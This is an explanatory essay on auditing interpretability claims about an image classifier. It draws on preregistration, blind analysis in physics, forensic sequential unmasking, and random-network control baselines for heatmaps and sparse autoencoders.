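> The classifier's label for a water bird does not depend on whether the bird is on water. The auditor will draw 500 random photographs from the agency's archive that show a water bird on water and that the classifier labels correctly. The auditor will replace the water in each photograph with land and, separately, with different water. The percentage of labels that change with land will exceed the percentage that change with different water by less than 5 points. The claim passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for this difference is below 5 points, and fails if the whole interval is above. The test is void if different water changes more than 25 labels.

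The written claim includes the property, the photographs, the intervention, the expected effect and the result that would refute the claim. The 5 points should come from the agency, which knows how much error it can tolerate in its counts.

Let $n_L$ be the number of photographs whose label changes only on land, and $n_W$ the number whose label changes only on different water. With $n=500$, the difference and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

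$$d=\frac{n_L-n_W}{n},\qquad d\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{n_L+n_W-\frac{(n_L-n_W)^2}{n}}$$

Photographs whose label changes in both versions cancel out. Four invented results show how the rule works:

| Labels changed on land | Labels changed on different water | Changed in both | Difference in points (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 8 | 6 | 2.0 (0.5 to 3.5) | Pass |
| 140 | 10 | 8 | 26.0 (22.1 to 29.9) | Fail |
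| 40 | 15 | 10 | 5.0 (2.7 to 7.3) | Undecided |
| 90 | 80 | 70 | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.1) | Void |

The last result would have passed if the team had looked only at the difference. But editing in different water changed 80 labels, so the editing probably disrupted the classifier too much for the test to show anything about land.

A pass would support only half of the team's original claim. The classifier that answers "water bird" if it detects either a bill or water would still label a duck on a lawn correctly, because the duck keeps its bill, but it would also call a robin on a pond a "water bird". The team therefore also has to register a test that puts land birds on water, and pass both tests. Averages can also hide bad cases. Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of the objects they tested, at least one background could make a network answer with the background's class.

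### Choosing which heatmaps to show

The agency may still want to see heatmaps, and cherry-picked ones would mislead it. The simplest protection is to draw the photographs at random from a stated collection and record the seed, the number that starts the random generator, so that anyone can repeat the draw. The auditor should choose the seed, because the team could otherwise try one seed after another until it got a flattering sample. If 80% of a classifier's heatmaps centre on the bird, the team would need only about 15 attempts, on average, to get twelve heatmaps that all do.

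The number of heatmaps also has to be fixed beforehand, or the team could stop after a good run. If all $n$ randomly drawn heatmaps centre on the bird, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as low as

$$0.05^{1/n}$$

If all twelve heatmaps in a random sample centre on the bird, the team can be 95% confident that at least 78% of all heatmaps do. To show with the same confidence that at least 95% do, the team would need a sample of 59 heatmaps that all centre on the bird. The display should include every sampled heatmap, even those that miss the bird and those for photographs that the classifier gets wrong.

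If the software scales each heatmap's colours to that map's own range of values, a faint map looks as vivid as a strong one. The team should use one colour scale for all the heatmaps, and fix it in advance along with the heatmap method and the network layer. The team also needs a rule for when a heatmap counts as being on the bird, for example when at least half of its total brightness falls inside an outline of the bird drawn beforehand.

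### Freezing choices before the result is visible

A plan is only useful if the team can't change it later without anyone noticing. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) archived its criteria with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. It also stated the conclusion for each possible outcome in advance. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the software won't run the experiment if the plan differs from the archived version. The same approach works for AI evaluators. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) makes an AI agent commit to a complete statistical test before it generates any queries.

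A hash doesn't prove when someone wrote the file. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) discloses that its registrations are timestamped records in the project's own repository, not entries in an outside registry. The team could show that its plan came first by emailing it to the agency before the auditor draws the photographs.

Physicists go further and hide the result until they finish the analysis. In *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, Roodman defines a blind analysis as a measurement made without looking at the answer. This guards against the habit, described in *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, of looking for bugs when a result disagrees with expectations and stopping once it agrees. Roodman points to suspiciously close agreement among measurements of the relative lifetimes of two particles. By chance,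 the measurements would have agreed less closely 98.5% of the time.

Physicists can hide a result from themselves in several ways. When searching for a rare event, they can avoid looking at data from the region where it should appear until they have fixed their selection rules. When making a precise measurement, they can have a computer add a secret number to the answer. Sometimes a graph would reveal the answer, so physicists on the BABAR particle experiment flipped one of two curves and shifted both by a hidden amount. They could then check the data for problems without seeing the difference they were trying to measure.

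*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025) used two kinds of blinding to measure the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. Physicists outside the collaboration altered the frequency of the experiment's clock, and each analysis group worked with its own secret offset. When the groups switched to a shared offset to compare their work, two of the seven analyses needed minor corrections. The clock blinding was removed only after everything else was complete and frozen.

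The bird team could do something similar. It would choose the heatmap method, layer and colour scale on practice photographs, while the auditor kept the 500 test photographs sealed. During the swap test, the auditor could randomly rename the two backgrounds A and B, so that the team could look for bugs without knowing which was land. This would work if the result were close, but the team could tell which background was land from a score of 140 against 10.

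Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, objects that blinding makes errors and surprises harder to find, and that there is little evidence of bias in physics to justify it. Golub also quotes two advocates of the method, who concede that perhaps no blind technique works when people identify signals by inspecting events one at a time. People who judge heatmaps by eye work the same way, which is a good reason to base the verdict on a computed number. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) support wider use of blind analysis but regard its effectiveness as a question for future research.

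### Exploring first and confirming afterwards

Preregistration allows exploration, although many interpretability researchers would object to it because their work is exploratory. Nobody planning a test of the horse classifier would have thought to register a prediction about source tags. But researchers can look at whatever they like in one set of photographs, then write down what they think they have found and test it on photographs they haven't seen.

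In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) wrote down their criteria before testing a finding on new data. They had measured how much one component's effect on the output of GPT-2 small, an early language model, depended on the state of an earlier component. In a typical run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its usual size. Because they had chosen this analysis after seeing the data, they called the finding exploratory, registered two criteria for a small change, and then collected data on 24 new prompts. The results met both criteria for all eight types of prompt. But the plan required every criterion to pass, and a planned comparison with other components remained unresolved, so they still call the finding exploratory.

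*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) presents the Predict-Intervene-Validate pipeline, which divides confirmation into three stages. Researchers first derive a prediction from the supposed mechanism and register it before generating the test data. They then alter the mechanism, with controls, and check whether larger alterations have larger effects. Finally, they test whether the claim holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

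Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, which are simple and process a sequence one item at a time. In a blind test on 300 newly trained networks, the prediction achieved an AUROC of 0.97, meaning it would rank a random positive case above a random negative one 97% of the time. Altering the mechanism broke it in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their preregistered thresholds, which suggests the thresholds were demanding.

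Bugaud designed the pipeline for claims about populations of networks, but the bird team has only one classifier. The team could use unseen photographs instead of unseen networks, but then its conclusion would apply only to that classifier. If the team retrains the classifier, the agency will need a new test.

### What preregistration cannot catch

A team that plans its test in advance can commit itself to a bad one. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) preregistered the prediction that a measure of twisting in a language model's internal space would be higher where SAE features were active. It was lower, and under the plan Richards had to report the prediction as false. But the plan couldn't establish why the measure was lower, and Richards lists several possible causes, including distortion from the measurement itself.

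A threshold can also be too easy to pass. Kadu and colleagues chose their limits after the exploratory stage, and point out that one was more than ten times the typical value they had already seen. Passing it was therefore weak evidence, so they rely more on the other.

A plan also doesn't show what the team had already looked at before writing it. Sahoo and colleagues disclose that they had run their Waterbirds test data once before freezing their choices, and say they changed nothing as a result. A less honest team could run the swap test privately, register it only if it passed, and leave no trace. The auditor should therefore draw the photographs from an archive the team has never had access to.

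Careful researchers can also choose different analyses. In 2015, Silberzahn and Uhlmann described an experiment in which 29 research teams used the same data to study whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. Preregistration would have stopped each team from switching methods after seeing its result, but the teams could still have registered different methods and reached different answers.

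Finally, a plan can fix the photographs, the colours and the question without controlling what evaluators have read before they answer it.

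## Controlling the order in which evaluators see information

If the auditor reads the team's covering letter before looking at the heatmaps, nobody can find out afterwards how the auditor would have interpreted the heatmaps without it. It takes little effort to look at the heatmaps first, write down what they seem to show, and then read the letter. Forensic scientists have made this order into a procedure, which they first proposed for DNA and later extended to almost any expert judgement.

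### From DNA profiles to a general procedure

DNA from a crime scene is often degraded or mixed with other people's, so an analyst has to decide which alleles (the genetic variants that make up a DNA profile) are present, how many people contributed to the sample, and whether the test missed anything. *Sequential Unmasking* (Krane, Ford and colleagues, 2008) argued that analysts who already know the suspect's profile may answer these questions in whatever way fits that profile.

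They proposed changing the order of the work so that the analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample before seeing any known person's profile, and lists the alleles that would include or exclude someone as a contributor. The analyst then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim of a sexual assault, and updates the list. The laboratory calculates how common profiles that fit the list are in the population. The analyst sees the suspect's profile only after this calculation.

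Krane and colleagues would have a case manager hold that profile in the meantime. The case manager knows the whole case, decides what to test, and keeps irrelevant details from the analyst. They also suggest an "information firewall" to stop case managers from leaking information by accident.

The 2008 procedure let analysts revise their first interpretation without limit as long as they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, considered this too lenient, because documentation makes a biased change easier to spot but does not prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking (LSU), has examiners reason only from the evidence to the suspect and restricts later changes. In the form they discuss most fully, examiners also record their confidence in each first judgement.

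The restriction could be a cap on the number of changes, or a rule that examiners may add to their first analysis but not delete from it. It could also depend on confidence, so that an examiner could freely revise a feature marked as doubtful, but changing one marked as certain would be forbidden or would require review by a second examiner who doesn't know the result. According to Dror, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because of the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

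LSU was designed for comparing two things, such as a pair of fingerprints, but a pathologist or an interpretability auditor often has nothing to compare. In 2021, Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version, LSU-E, for expert decisions of any kind. It is also meant to reduce inconsistency between experts, which can be large even without bias. LSU-E puts information in order by three criteria, as Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, explain:

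- Biasing power is how strongly a piece of information pushes the examiner towards a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on the beliefs, feelings or knowledge of the person reading it.
- Relevance is how essential it is to the task.

Examiners should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Operation makalu air crash* gives examples from identifying the dead by their teeth. Asking a family whether the deceased had "his upper right tooth extracted" is strongly biasing because it suggests the answer. A photograph of the teeth is usually more objective than a chart filled in by hand. The materials used in fillings are more relevant than a history of gum disease.

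### The worksheet

Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a form. For each piece of information, the user writes down what it is and where it came from, then rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion. Low ratings are good, so the scales in effect measure biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance. The user then explains the ratings and notes what will be done to limit any harm, such as holding the information back until a later step. These are some of the ratings that Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest:

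| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample, for comparison | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Ranked results of a fingerprint database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's verdict | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The suspect's sample is strongly biasing, but examiners need it, so under LSU-E they see it late. A confession is rated as even more biasing and contains no information about the prints, so the case manager can leave it out altogether. Laboratories may set cut-off ratings above which examiners never see an item, but Quigley-McBride and colleagues do not say what the cut-offs should be.

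They suggest that one analyst run the database search and shuffle the ranked candidates before passing them to the main examiner. The examiner would see the ranking only after judging the shuffled candidates, and would have to justify any change of mind. A researcher searching thousands of SAE features for one that responds to water birds could similarly have a script shuffle the best candidates and hide their scores.

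### The evidence that order matters

Before comparing a crime-scene fingerprint with another print, an examiner decides whether it has enough detail to be usable. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim had examiners make this decision either with the print alone or with a comparison print beside it. The comparison print should have made no difference, since it doesn't change the detail in the crime-scene print.

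When the comparison print did not match, examiners were more inclined to call the crime-scene print suitable, even if it was very poor. When the comparison print matched, they were less likely to call the crime-scene print suitable and more likely to call it questionable, even if it was very good. The effects were weaker but still present among professionally certified examiners.

The direction of these effects is surprising. If examiners had read features of the clear print into the blurred one, as the FBI examiner apparently did, a matching print would presumably have made the blurred one look more usable. The study is therefore good evidence that seeing a comparison print changes the judgement, but a poor basis for predicting the direction of the change. It also doesn't show that judgements made without a comparison print were better.

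*Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (Thompson, 2018) reports an experiment in which 46 bloodstain examiners each looked at 12 laboratory-made stains. For each stain, they weighed the true cause against a plausible false one, sometimes from the stain alone and sometimes after reading other information. Other scientific findings and details of the investigation swayed them, but a colleague's opinion did not. The worksheet rates a colleague's verdict 4 out of 5 for biasing power, so its ratings are best treated as starting points that may not carry over between fields.

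### Whether LSU makes examiners more accurate

There is evidence that order affects judgements, but very little that LSU improves them. The biologist Jeffrey Wells responded to the 2008 proposal that nobody knew how often DNA analysts were biased, and that if laboratories adopted the procedure, nobody would know whether it had helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner, objected that half of the eight studies cited in its support had tested students. One of these, with 48 forensic science students, found that seeing the known print had no effect.

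In their answer, Krane and colleagues defended a 1984 handwriting study by Miller. Its 12 "students" included four working document examiners, and the other eight had completed their training. Six of the 12 received incriminating information and handwriting from a single suspect, and four of them wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed three forged cheques. The other six received no such information and handwriting from three suspects, and all of them correctly ruled out all three. If the four errors had nothing to do with the group, the probability that all four would fall in the first group is

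$$\binom{6}{4}\Big/\binom{12}{4}=\frac{15}{495}\approx 0.03$$

The result is suggestive, but the groups differed in two ways, and the second group never saw the incriminating information. The study therefore supports withholding information or adding more suspects rather than changing the order.

Experience with police lineups is a reason for caution. Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Gaze Behavior in Sequential Versus Simultaneous Presentation of Signatures*, note that laboratory studies mostly favoured showing witnesses one face at a time over showing them all together. Field studies then gave unclear or opposite results. Sequential lineups differ from linear sequential unmasking (LSU), but they also looked like an obvious improvement. Merlino and colleagues add that nobody had tested sequential presentation for signatures, although document examiners in Australia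 had been discussing it.

Krane and colleagues argue that laboratories need not wait for proof before adopting sequential unmasking, because it costs almost nothing and observer bias is among the best-established findings in psychology. That is a reasonable argument for using the procedure, but not for trusting the resulting verdicts more. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which mock jurors gave more weight to experts who had followed such procedures. If the procedures don't make experts more accurate, this extra weight is undeserved, and a neatly completed log could become another kind of trust junk.

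### A proposed order for the bird classifier

No published study appears to have tested sequential unmasking on people who evaluate interpretability claims. The adaptation below is therefore a proposal, and the ratings are invented. It needs two people at the auditing firm. A case manager deals with the team, agrees on the test plan and keeps the covering letter. The auditor sees only what the case manager releases, in this order:

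| Step | Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The claim, reworded as a question, and the photographs without heatmaps | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Results of the background-swap tests | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | The heatmaps, without captions or the method's name | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | The method's name, the layer and the colour scale | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | The team's own reading of the heatmaps | 5 | 4 | 3 |
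| Never | The team's reputation and the results of its earlier audits | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The auditor sees the claim first because they can't run or check a test without knowing what it is about. But "the classifier looks at the bird" also reveals the answer the team wants, so the case manager can reword it as a question about whether the labels depend on the bird, the background or both. Working from only the photographs, the auditor outlines each bird and notes where bird and water will be hard to tell apart.

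The behavioural tests come before the heatmaps because they bear directly on the claim and leave little to interpret. The auditor still has to decide some things, such as whether an edited photograph is too badly damaged to count. A striking heatmap could influence those decisions if the auditor saw it first.

With this order, an auditor who has just seen 140 labels change when the water disappeared will probably look for water in the heatmaps. If the agency wants the heatmaps to count as separate evidence, the case manager should hold back the totals until the auditor has recorded a reading of every heatmap. The delay won't change the computed verdict, because the registered rule gives the same result whenever the auditor sees it.

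A more useful rule than ordering items by their ratings alone is to release each item after the auditor has recorded the judgements it might distort, and before any judgement that depends on it. The method's name, for example, has a lower total across the three ratings than the heatmaps, but it comes after them because it could change how the auditor reads them.

The final row is for information that the auditor does not need. Thompson reports that the US National Commission on Forensic Science defined information as relevant to a task only if it helps the examiner draw conclusions from the designated evidence by correctly applying an accepted method. The name "Grad-CAM" meets this standard because the auditor needs it to look up the method's known faults. The team's reputation does not, although the agency may reasonably consider it in its own decision.

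### A log with one revised judgement

The auditor records a judgement and a level of confidence at each step, and the case manager stores the entry before releasing the next item. The auditor may change a low-confidence judgement by giving a reason. Changing a high-confidence one requires a second evaluator, and nobody may delete an entry. This invented log follows one of the twelve photographs, which shows a duck on a pond:

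| Step | What the auditor has just seen | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photograph 7 | The belly touches the waterline, so bird and water will be hard to separate there. | High |
| 2 | Swap test: difference of 2.0 points (0.5 to 3.5) | The claim that the label does not depend on water passes under the registered rule. | Set by the rule |
| 3 | Heatmap 7, unlabelled | The brightest area is the water just below the duck. | Low |
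| 4 | Method: Grad-CAM on a 14-by-14 grid | **Revised:** cannot tell whether the brightest area is bird or water. One cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, and this one includes both. | High |
| 5 | The team's reading: "the map marks the duck's body" | No change. The grid is too coarse to show this. | High |

The revision is legitimate because it rests on the size of the cells, not on what the team wants, and the same reason would apply if the first reading had been "bird". The auditor must therefore recheck every other heatmap whose brightest cell lies on a waterline, including those that seemed to support the team. A heatmap centred on a bill well above the water needs no revision.

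Suppose instead that the auditor had changed "water" to "bird" at step 5 and given the team's reading as the reason. The change might still be correct, since the team may have noticed something the auditor missed. But the agency could see from the log that the auditor's agreement came from the team's reading, and would know not to count it as independent support.

### When the missing context matters

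An evaluator who works without context can miss something important. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* recommends, in line with LSU-E, that a forensic pathologist examine the body before anything else. The pathologist who carried out the autopsy on George Floyd, whom a police officer killed in 2020 by kneeling on his neck, chose not to watch the video of the killing first, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in a *Letter to the Editor* about LSU-E, call the consequences of hiding the wrong information "potentially disastrous". They argue that an investigation of a sudden death in custody should start from the circumstances of the death and never set them aside.

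LSU-E's defenders can reply that it delays relevant information rather than withholding it. This is only a partial answer, because the circumstances also affect what a pathologist looks for, and an autopsy is hard to repeat. Delay is less of a problem for an auditor, who may learn from the method's name at step 4 that the heatmaps needed a different check but can still run it then, because the photographs and the classifier will not have changed.

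Context also helps people decide where to look. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of 32 studies (Udo, van der Kemp and de Poot, 2026), points out that investigators cannot dust every surface for fingerprints, so they need some idea of what happened. But a firm idea of what to look for can make people miss other things. The review describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. Twenty of them did not notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule, although most had looked straight at it.

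An auditor who checks only whether each heatmap falls on the bird could similarly miss a source tag in the corner. So at step 3, the auditor should describe everything that stands out in a heatmap before answering the question about birds and backgrounds.

Freeman and Strömmer suggest a check afterwards in which the investigator imagines the same facts with different people, for example by asking whether the cause of death would look the same if a civilian had knelt on someone's neck. Similarly, the auditor could ask whether heatmap 7 would have read the same way if the team had claimed that its classifier relies on water. This is easy, but it depends on people honestly imagining how they would have reacted. Giving the reversed claim to a second evaluator and comparing the two readings would be more reliable.

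### Who can hold the information back

A researcher who makes an explanation image is the least able to use LSU, because they cannot forget their own hypothesis. They can only delay seeing information that does not exist yet or that somebody else holds. For instance, a colleague could make heatmaps for photographs the researcher has never seen, mix them with heatmaps from other networks, and hand them over unlabeled. The researcher would still know the hypothesis, but not which heatmaps should support it.

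In peer review, a journal's software could act as the case manager by showing reviewers the images and asking for a short description before it reveals the captions and abstract. AI evaluators may be the easiest to control, since a researcher can start a new session for each image and release one item at a time. A model could still recognise a well-known image from its training data, and once the claim has appeared in a session, asking the model to ignore it works no better than asking a person to.

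Forensic laboratories have found case managers more practical than critics expected. Thompson's group interviewed 56 laboratory directors and section heads from 11 agencies around the world. Some were already successfully using procedures that others dismissed as impractical. In some disciplines, controlling context even sped up the work, because examiners spent less time reading irrelevant details. *Contextual Information Management* (2018) describes a New Zealand agency's protocol for bloodstains, which was designed to remove irrelevant context with little disruption to the agency's workflow. Thompson reports that the trial was successful. These findings are about whether the procedures are feasible, not whether they make examiners more accurate. In a separate survey, 174 of 488 US laboratory directors replied. Most recognised contextual bias as a potential problem, but most of their laboratories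 had not introduced procedures to control context.

A small research group with nobody to spare can get much of the benefit from a script that displays images in random order, saves each answer, and only then shows the label. Somebody still has to rate the relevance of each piece of information before anyone looks at an image, because the script can't do this.

### An interpretability study that hid the labels

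Some interpretability researchers already hide information from evaluators. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, May 2026) compared three ways of synthesising images for features of the vision model DINOv3. The features came from a transcoder, a variant of an SAE. MACO adjusts an image directly to activate the feature. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce images that activate it. EnergyDPS, the paper's own method, steers an image generator towards the feature without using text.

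Six raters, four people and two AI models, judged the results for 100 randomly chosen features. For each feature and method, they saw a grid of four images without the method's name or the feature's number. They described what the four images had in common and scored how clear it was from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (a very clear one). These are their average scores:

| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
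|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, which is fairly strong evidence that its images are clearer. The size of its lead is much less certain. Its lead over MACO was 0.13 points for the first person and 2.55 for the third. The human averages that Zhou and colleagues report (1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS) also appear to cover only the first three people. The averages for all four are 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88, which keeps EnergyDPS first but puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer.

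Hiding the labels protected the scores from raters who might have favoured a method they knew was new. But the study used blinding rather than LSU. Because the raters never learned the method's name, it has no judgements from before and after to compare, and can't show how much the name would have changed their scores. Houck (2022), in a chapter also called *Sequential Unmasking*, describes sequential unmasking as a way of rethinking blind testing to suit forensic practice. The bird proposal uses both blinding and sequential unmasking. The auditor never learns the team's reputation, and learns the method's name only after reading the heatmaps.

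The labels may also have been easy to guess. According to Zhou and colleagues, activation maximisation, the family of methods that includes MACO, often produces high-frequency artefacts, whereas EnergyDPS keeps its images close to natural photographs. Anyone who knows the field could probably tell the two apart. They could probably also tell heatmap methods apart, since Grad-CAM produces soft blobs and guided backpropagation produces something like a line drawing.

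A case manager could redraw all the heatmaps on the same coarse grid and in the same colours, although this would discard detail that the finer methods are meant to provide. Synthesised images are harder to disguise because their style is part of what the rater is judging. Researchers can at least measure the problem by asking raters to guess the method after scoring each grid. Someone guessing at random among three methods would get about 100 of the 300 grids right, and would get 114 or more right only about 5% of the time. A rater who did much better than that would not have been blind to the method.

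The instructions asked raters how clearly the images showed a shared concept, so the scores measured plausibility. Even perfect blinding would not have made them a measure of faithfulness. Zhou and colleagues handled faithfulness separately, by tuning each method until its images activated the features to a similar degree (15.34 to 16.51 on average). This makes the clarity comparison fairer, but strong activation doesn't establish that the concept a rater sees is the one the feature responds to.

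Suppose a feature responds to a particular curve, and an image generator draws that curve as a swan's neck in all four images. The images would activate the feature strongly, and every rater could write "swans" and give them a 4. EnergyDPS also did best on Zhou and colleagues' measure of how closely the raters' descriptions agreed, but in this example the raters would agree perfectly and all be wrong. To catch the mistake, somebody would have to show the network curves without swans, and swans whose necks are hidden.

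## Comparing the real explanation with decoys

Twelve convincing heatmaps are strong evidence only if a classifier that ignores the bird would rarely produce equally convincing ones. The earlier calculation used an invented rate of 80%, but the auditor can measure the rate by running a control model, such as a classifier that uses only the background, through the same explanation method. If 16 of the control's 20 heatmaps also seem to centre on the bird, the invented rate was about right, and the team's heatmaps prove almost nothing. If only one does, the team's heatmaps are much stronger evidence.

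Hiding the team's letter from the auditor can't replace the decoys. If Grad-CAM highlights the most prominent object regardless of what the classifier relies on, even an auditor with no expectations will see a highlighted duck.

### Explanations of systems with nothing to explain

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 1,000 spots where nothing is happening, about 50 will pass a test at the 5% significance level by chance.

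*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. It defines a dead salmon as running a full analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still getting an explanation. Its simplest example is a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, whose internal activity appeared to track whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The standard correction for multiple tests would remove that result. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with guessing but no larger than in a random network.

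The paper tests for such cases with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a network's internal activity. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the probe's accuracy on the trained network, and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ its accuracy on $B$ networks with random weights. Then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

This p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the trained network is no different from the random ones. With 19 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/20, or 0.05.

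Probes on every layer of the trained BERT told positive reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But no layer's result was distinguishable from those of 100 random copies of the network. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the input words and survives passing through random layers.

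A control can also support a claim. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the representations of place names predicted latitude and longitude fairly well before the network had processed them. Passing them through random layers made the predictions worse, while the trained layers improved them slightly. By the final layers, predictions from the trained network were clearly better than those from the random one, so the trained network had learned something about geography beyond what was in its input.

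*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied this kind of control to SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, an AI model described what the feature responded to, then used the description to judge whether the right words had been marked in a set of examples.

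In many settings, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained network but replaced each word's representation with fresh random noise, and scores fell almost to chance. The scores therefore reflected structure in the input but did not reliably show whether the network had learned anything.

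Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has the kind of structure that SAEs detect, and that a random network largely preserves it. Features from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, even in late layers, while those from trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. The average score did not reflect what training had added. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of language models and do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features. Still, a grid of photographs that all show blue water could arise in a similar way, because patches of blue water resemble each other before any network processes them.

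*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. For each SAE feature, the encoder determines when the feature is active, and the decoder determines which direction it adds to the reconstruction. In one baseline, the decoder directions started out random and could turn only a limited amount during training. In the paper's summary, the random baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, on finding features that track a concept, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, on using features to edit the model's answers.

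These figures overstate how well the baselines did, because they come from the best baseline on each test. The one that scored 0.73 on editing scored only 0.66 on tracking concepts. It was also far from fully random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which let them turn by up to 37 degrees. A turn that large can give a direction a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point, while two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

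More importantly, this baseline's encoder could learn freely, and the interpretability score depends on when a feature is active. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Their results are good evidence that features can score high without well-learned directions, but weaker evidence that random features are as interpretable as trained ones.

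The gap of 0.03 in interpretability is probably real too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated that a difference between two single runs must be at least 0.016 to be distinguishable from noise. That threshold comes from a different SAE, so it is only a rough guide here.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. This test gives the clearest result in the paper because they could check what the SAEs found against the right answer. With realistic differences in how often features occurred, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9% of the true features.

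Their comparison of image grids is closest to the auditor's problem. They compared SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, with matching SAEs that had random weights. In two of the four layers, some trained features showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in the other two layers were ambiguous. The paper shows these grids but doesn't measure how often people could tell the trained features from the random ones.

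### Which control to use

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that different controls answer different questions, and asks researchers to report which one they chose. These are four options for the bird classifier:

| Control | Claim it tests | What a clear difference would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Same network with random weights | The heatmap depends on what the classifier learned | What it learned |
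| Copy saved early in training | The heatmap reflects something learned later | Whether that was about birds or backgrounds |
| Same classifier, heatmap for "land bird" | The heatmap is specific to the label "water bird" | Whether the highlighted pixels show a bird or water |
| Classifier known to use only the background | The heatmap can distinguish this classifier from one that ignores the bird | Whether the classifier also uses the background, or something else entirely |

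Comparing heatmaps with those from a network with random weights is the easiest control to run and to pass. Adebayo and colleagues found that some heatmap methods fail even this test. Passing it doesn't show whether a classifier relies on the bird, because a classifier that relies entirely on water would also produce heatmaps that differ from those of a random network.

A copy saved early in training is more like the finished classifier. Suppose the early copy labels 60% of photographs correctly and the finished one 95%. If their heatmaps look alike, what the heatmaps show can't explain the improvement. Saved copies can also expose a bad way of scoring explanations. Chanin found that an SAE's scores on two measures in a standard set of SAE tests could fall the longer it trained, which scoring only the finished SAE would not have revealed.

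A heatmap for another label requires no training, but overlap between the two heatmaps is hard to interpret because the same bill can count towards one label and against the other.

The background classifier is the only one of these controls that directly tests the team's claim. The auditor could build it by pasting birds onto backgrounds at random and labeling each picture by its background, so that the bird carries no information about the label. It should have the same architecture as the team's classifier, and both sets of heatmaps should come from the same method and layer.

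The auditor also has to confirm that the control's labels change when the background changes but not when the bird does. If land birds appeared on land more often than expected by chance, the control could have learned to use the bird.

### One real image among nineteen decoys

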